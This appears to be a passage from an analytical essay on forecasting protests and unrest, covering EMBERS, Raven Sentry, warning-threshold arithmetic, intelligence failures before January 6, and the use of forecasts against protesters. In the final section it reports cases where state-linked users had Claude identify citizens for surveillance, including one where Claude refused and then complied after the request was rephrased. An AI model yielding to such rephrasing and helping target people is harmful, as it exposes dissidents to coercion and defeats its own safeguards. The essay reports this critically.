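The automated summaries also gave analysts some context. The summary for Caracas in February 2014 shows that EMBERS had issued five similar warnings, all within the previous two days, a sign that something had just changed. But it also dates one of the events behind the protests to December 16, 2014, ten months after the warning, presumably because the software misread a date. Readers who notice such an error may trust the forecast less, but without the summary they could not have checked the forecast at all. Another tool let analysts remove a data source and see how the warnings changed, which would help anyone who suspected that bots were inflating the Twitter counts.

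Muthiah and colleagues don't report how many analysts used EMBERS, how often they acted on its warnings or whether the warnings changed any decisions. The evidence that EMBERS was useful for warning is therefore mainly its developers' impression.

### Official claims and the evidence behind them

In October 2016 Andrew Hallman, who ran the CIA's digital directorate, said at an event co-hosted by Nextgov that the agency could in some instances anticipate social unrest "three to five days out" (Nextgov, *CIA Can Anticipate Social Unrest 'Three to Five Days' Out*, 2016). The article gives no cases, hit rate or number of false alarms, so it's unclear how often the CIA's forecasts were right. Hallman's claim is plausible, since the HRL team's forecasts came 3.8 days ahead on average using public data alone, but for the same reason it doesn't show that the CIA could do anything unusual.

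Hallman also said that policymakers had decades of confidence in traditional spying and had been much harder to persuade to rely on deep learning. This was changing, he said, because analysts were getting better at explaining their results. Good explanations would make policymakers more likely to believe wrong forecasts as well as correct ones.

Raven Sentry was a US Army tool that estimated where insurgents in Afghanistan were likely to attack. Thomas Spahr, an Army colonel, described it in *Raven Sentry* (2024), an article in the Army War College's journal, Parameters. Intelligence staff built the tool as US forces were shrinking, and it combined records of past attacks with public data such as weather and news. Spahr reports that by October 2020 it was 70% accurate, about as accurate as human analysts but much faster. According to The Economist, this meant that when the tool gave an attack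 a probability of 80 to 90%, its highest range, an attack followed 70% of the time.

The figure is therefore a precision, and it suggests that the tool was somewhat overconfident. Judging the tool also requires knowing its recall and the usual rate of attacks in each district. Raven Sentry forecast attacks in a war already under way, which is usually easier than forecasting the start of unrest. Its use ended with the US withdrawal in 2021.

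A newer government programme is in South Africa, where the state-owned insurer SASRIA covers losses from civil unrest that ordinary policies exclude. Malinga (2026), in *AI helps SASRIA forecast national risks*, reports that SASRIA and a national research council are combining social media and other data to identify possible unrest weeks ahead. Muzi Dladla, a SASRIA executive, acknowledged that they cannot necessarily predict exactly when people will destroy property, and said that humans would interpret the results. Neither Dladla nor the council's engineer gave accuracy figures.

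Insurers are good customers for this kind of forecast because they can set prices and reserves from a ranking of places by risk over the coming months, without knowing the day of a riot. Their claims records would also provide independent ground truth. SASRIA could publish its forecasts after a delay and compare them with the claims that followed. Much less is public about the forecasting systems that US agencies run today, so outsiders can't judge their accuracy.

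### Choosing when to warn

Anyone who uses a probability for warning has to decide how high it must be before they act. The rule for releasing EMBERS warnings applies here too, with a threshold of *F*/(*F* + *M*), where *F* is the loss from a false alarm and *M* the loss from a missed crisis. At this threshold, the expected loss from warning, (1 − *p*)*F*, equals the expected loss from staying silent, *pM*, where *p* is the probability of a crisis. If the loss from a missed crisis is 20 times the loss from a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. A set of warnings is then worth sending as a whole if more than 4.8% of them are correct.

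Several of the country models pass this test, although their precision looks very poor. The last column gives the saving compared with never warning, measured in false alarms.

| Model | Warnings | Correct | Precision | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict Forecast, after five years of peace (per ten onsets) | about 10 | 2 | 20% | 32 |
| Goldstone and colleagues, riskiest fifth | 251 | 18 | 7.2% | 127 |
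| Duke civil war model, looser cut-off | 260 | 15 | 5.8% | 55 |
| Leadership changes, strict cut-off | 81 | 4 | 4.9% | 3 |
| Leadership changes, loose cut-off | 2,221 | 22 | 1.0% | −1,759 |

The calculation assumes that a correct warning lets the user avoid the entire cost of the crisis, which favors the forecasts. If a warning prevents only half of the damage, the threshold rises to 1/11, or 9.1%, and only Conflict Forecast would still produce a saving. A government that can do little about a coming coup should therefore require a much higher probability before it acts.

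A low threshold also produces many false alarms. Suppose a ministry watches 150 countries. Each month, five of them have a 15% chance of a crisis, 15 have a 6% chance, and the other 130 have a 0.3% chance. On average, about two crises begin each month.

| Policy | Warnings a month | Crises caught | False alarms | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never warn | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40.8 |
| Warn above 10% | 5 | 0.75 | 4.25 | 30.1 |
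| Warn above 4.8% | 20 | 1.65 | 18.35 | 26.2 |
| Warn about every country | 150 | 2.04 | 147.96 | 148.0 |

The 4.8% threshold has the lowest cost, but it produces 240 warnings a year, of which about 220 are false. A minister who checked ten at random would have a 42% chance of finding all ten false, and might reasonably conclude that the system did not work.

The formula assumes that people respond to every warning. If the ministry ignores half of them, the monthly cost of the low threshold rises from 26.2 to 33.5, and the stricter policy, with five warnings that the ministry always acts on, becomes the better choice. In this example, the low threshold is better only if the ministry acts on at least 73% of its warnings. The EMBERS review does not report how false alarms affected analysts' attention, so it does not provide a basis for estimating the real figure.

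Part of the solution is to attach different responses to different probabilities. Having an analyst read a country's local press for a week takes few resources, so a 5% risk can justify it. If evacuating staff unnecessarily costs 10 and failing to evacuate them before a crisis costs 20, evacuation is justified above a probability of 10/30, or 33%. The minister would then hear about only a few cases, and analysts would still have looked at the others.

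### January 6, 2021

In some crises, institutions have the information they need and still fail to use it. On January 6, 2021, supporters of President Donald Trump broke into the US Capitol to stop Congress from certifying the election. *Capitol Attack* (2023), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that all ten federal agencies it reviewed had identified potential threats of violence beforehand, and that two of them, the FBI and the Capitol Police, had identified credible threats.

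A 2023 report by the majority staff of the Senate Homeland Security Committee and a 2022 report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, *I&A Identified Threats prior to January 6, 2021*, describe much of the sequence of events. I&A is the department's Office of Intelligence and Analysis.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 21–22 | I&A and the FBI become aware of threats to attack the Capitol |
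| December 31 | The FBI's contract for Dataminr, software that flags threatening posts, ends |
| January 2 | I&A staff notice people sharing a map of the Capitol online |
| January 5, evening | Two FBI field offices issue the bureau's only reports specific to January 6 |
| January 6, 8:57 a.m. | A DHS watch officer writes that there is "no indication of civil disobedience" |
| January 6, 2:58 p.m. | With the Capitol in lockdown, I&A staff write that they have no credible information to pass on |
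| January 8 | I&A issues its first intelligence product about the threats |

According to the Senate staff, the FBI dismissed individual threats as not credible and did not fully consider what they meant together. For example, if 50 threats each have a 2% chance of being serious, a reader who judges them one at a time would reject all 50. If they are independent, though, the chance that at least one is serious is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. Real threats from the same forums are not independent, so the combined chance would be lower, but still far above 2%. Software that counts posts could help by showing that the total is rising even when no single post is convincing.

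Past events also misled the agencies, which expected fights between protesters and counter-protesters, as at earlier demonstrations, and paid less attention to the threat to the Capitol. An automated forecast could easily have made the same mistake. Predicting a protest on January 6 would have been easy, because the organisers had announced it weeks earlier, and the forecast might well have predicted violence too, because two previous protests over the election had turned violent. But a model trained on those protests would have had no example of a crowd storming Congress.

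I&A's threshold for reporting had also moved sharply. During the 2020 racial justice protests in Portland, its staff thought that almost anything was reportable, and they compiled what a department review described as essentially dossiers on people arrested there. After heavy criticism, I&A raised its standard, and from October 30 a lawyer and an oversight officer had to approve every open-source report related to the election. One collector told the inspector general that by January the threshold was so high that reporting on domestic terrorism threats was unfeasible. The department's guidelines allowed staff to report posts that showed a risk of violence in a tense period, even if the threats were not credible. In terms of the cost formula, I&A had moved its threshold in response to blame for earlier errors, although the cost of missing an attack on Congress had not fallen.

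The inquiries disagree about the FBI. DOJ OIG (2024), the Justice Department's inspector general, found that the bureau had taken significant and appropriate steps for its supporting role but had failed to ask its field offices what their informants knew, which the FBI's deputy director called a "basic step that was missed". But the inspector general found no potentially critical intelligence that the FBI had and law enforcement lacked, and the informants had known nothing more specific than what was in tips and on social media, so it is doubtful that more collection would have helped much. Lawfare's *A New Senate Report Undermines FBI Excuses About Jan. 6* quotes the Senate committee's chairman, Gary Peters, calling the attack "essentially planned in plain sight in social media".

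Even a clear warning might not have been enough. GAO had found earlier that the Capitol Police knew protesters might be armed and planned to target Congress, yet prepared for a manageable and mostly nonviolent protest. The police also did not share their threat reports with frontline officers.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A useful warning can look like a false alarm because, as Muthiah and colleagues point out, organisers may cancel a protest or fewer people may join it if the government responds to the grievance in time. Suppose a system issues 100 warnings, each with a 70% chance of being correct, and the government responds to 40 of them, halving the risk in those places. About 42 protests follow the other 60 warnings and 14 follow the 40, so the system's precision falls from 70% to 56%, even though its original forecasts were good.

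Retraining the model on these results would make the problem worse, because the model would learn that the same signs now lead to fewer protests. If the government then stopped responding, the risk would return to 70% while the forecast stayed at 56%. To avoid this, forecasters need to record what officials did after each warning and separately score the cases where they acted. A cleaner method would be to withhold a random selection of warnings and compare the outcomes, but few governments would agree to that for serious crises. The problem probably had little effect on the EMBERS scores, since nothing in the team's papers suggests that Latin American governments received the warnings.

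A response can also reduce one danger while hiding another. Before January 6, Washington's mayor asked counter-protesters to stay away and requested a lighter police presence. Stephanie Dobitsch, an I&A official, said these requests had a "major" influence on how her team judged the likelihood of violence. Fewer counter-protesters made street fights less likely, but the attack on the Capitol did not depend on their presence.

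A forecast can become impossible to check when officials respond with force. In China, people with grievances against local officials can petition higher authorities, and police often try to stop them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes users linked to China's police and state security who used Claude models to identify citizens likely to file grievances, so that officials could intercept them first. If police detain someone the forecast identified, no petition follows whether or not that person would have filed one, so the police can count the forecast as a success either way.

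### Using forecasts against protesters

Muthiah and colleagues defend their work against the criticism that it could help governments suppress dissent. They argue that governments learn from protests which issues people care about enough to make sacrifices for, and that forecasts could provide the same information with less economic damage and less risk to marchers and bystanders. They accept that both democracies and dictatorships could abuse the technology, but they favor transparent and accountable government rather than banning the research. They add that dictators often don't know what citizens really think, and that better information might persuade some to negotiate a transition instead of holding on until their regimes collapse.

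The first argument is hard to reconcile with its premise. If a protest is informative because it takes effort and risk, a forecast based on posts that take little of either loses much of that information. The argument about dictatorships depends on what rulers do with the knowledge, and in Anthropic's cases some of them used it for repression. One user had Claude name ten private citizens for "control", which included coercive questioning and close monitoring. Claude had refused an earlier request but complied after the user rephrased it. A local security bureau asked for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. An Iranian unit used Claude to analyse hundreds of thousands of posts and selected 39 opposition accounts to watch. Anthropic was looking for misuse, so we can't tell from these cases how common such use is compared with the peaceful response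 that Muthiah and colleagues hope for.

Civil liberties groups have objected to protest monitoring in democracies too. In October 2016, the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California reported that the company Geofeedia had marketed social media monitoring to police as a way to track protesters. Facebook, Instagram and Twitter restricted its access to their data. The main objection is that people who expect the police to read their posts may stop organising lawful protests. Critics of DHS's surveillance in 2020 also argued that its tactics violated protesters' First Amendment rights.

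Private companies now buy similar services. Boguslaw (2026), in The American Prospect, reports that intelligence firms sell threat reports on grassroots opponents of data centres, and that one firm, RANE, sent a product offering to the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. These reports focused less on the causes of the opposition than on its threat to corporate profits. Such clients are unlikely to address the grievance, which is the response Muthiah and colleagues hope for from governments.

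Anthropic also uses a monitoring service. Boguslaw reports that the service gave Anthropic's security team about an hour's notice that organisers had brought forward a protest in a city an executive was visiting. The team chose another route and a service entrance, which did not interfere with the protest. But the company also keeps records on people it considers a concern and reports some to the police. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* quotes a legal expert who warned that AI companies will feel pressure to report too many people as the companies become more unpopular.

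One possible safeguard is to forecast crowds and places without tracking individuals, as IARPA required of its teams. But this separation is hard to maintain because the evidence behind a forecast often contains names. EMBERS's summary for Caracas on February 18, 2014 listed the opposition leader Leopoldo López among the main people involved. López surrendered to the authorities at that day's march and was later sentenced to almost 14 years in prison. EMBERS had no known part in this, and his role was public, but such a summary could help a government decide whom to arrest.

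Anthropic's head of threat intelligence told Axios that AI is making surveillance cheaper without greatly changing whom governments target (*Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, 2026). Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but some users moved to open-source models, and Mali's government ran its surveillance platform on other models. A company can therefore slow this surveillance but can't prevent it. Muthiah and colleagues rely on accountable government as a safeguard, but governments are least accountable in the countries where protesters face the greatest danger.
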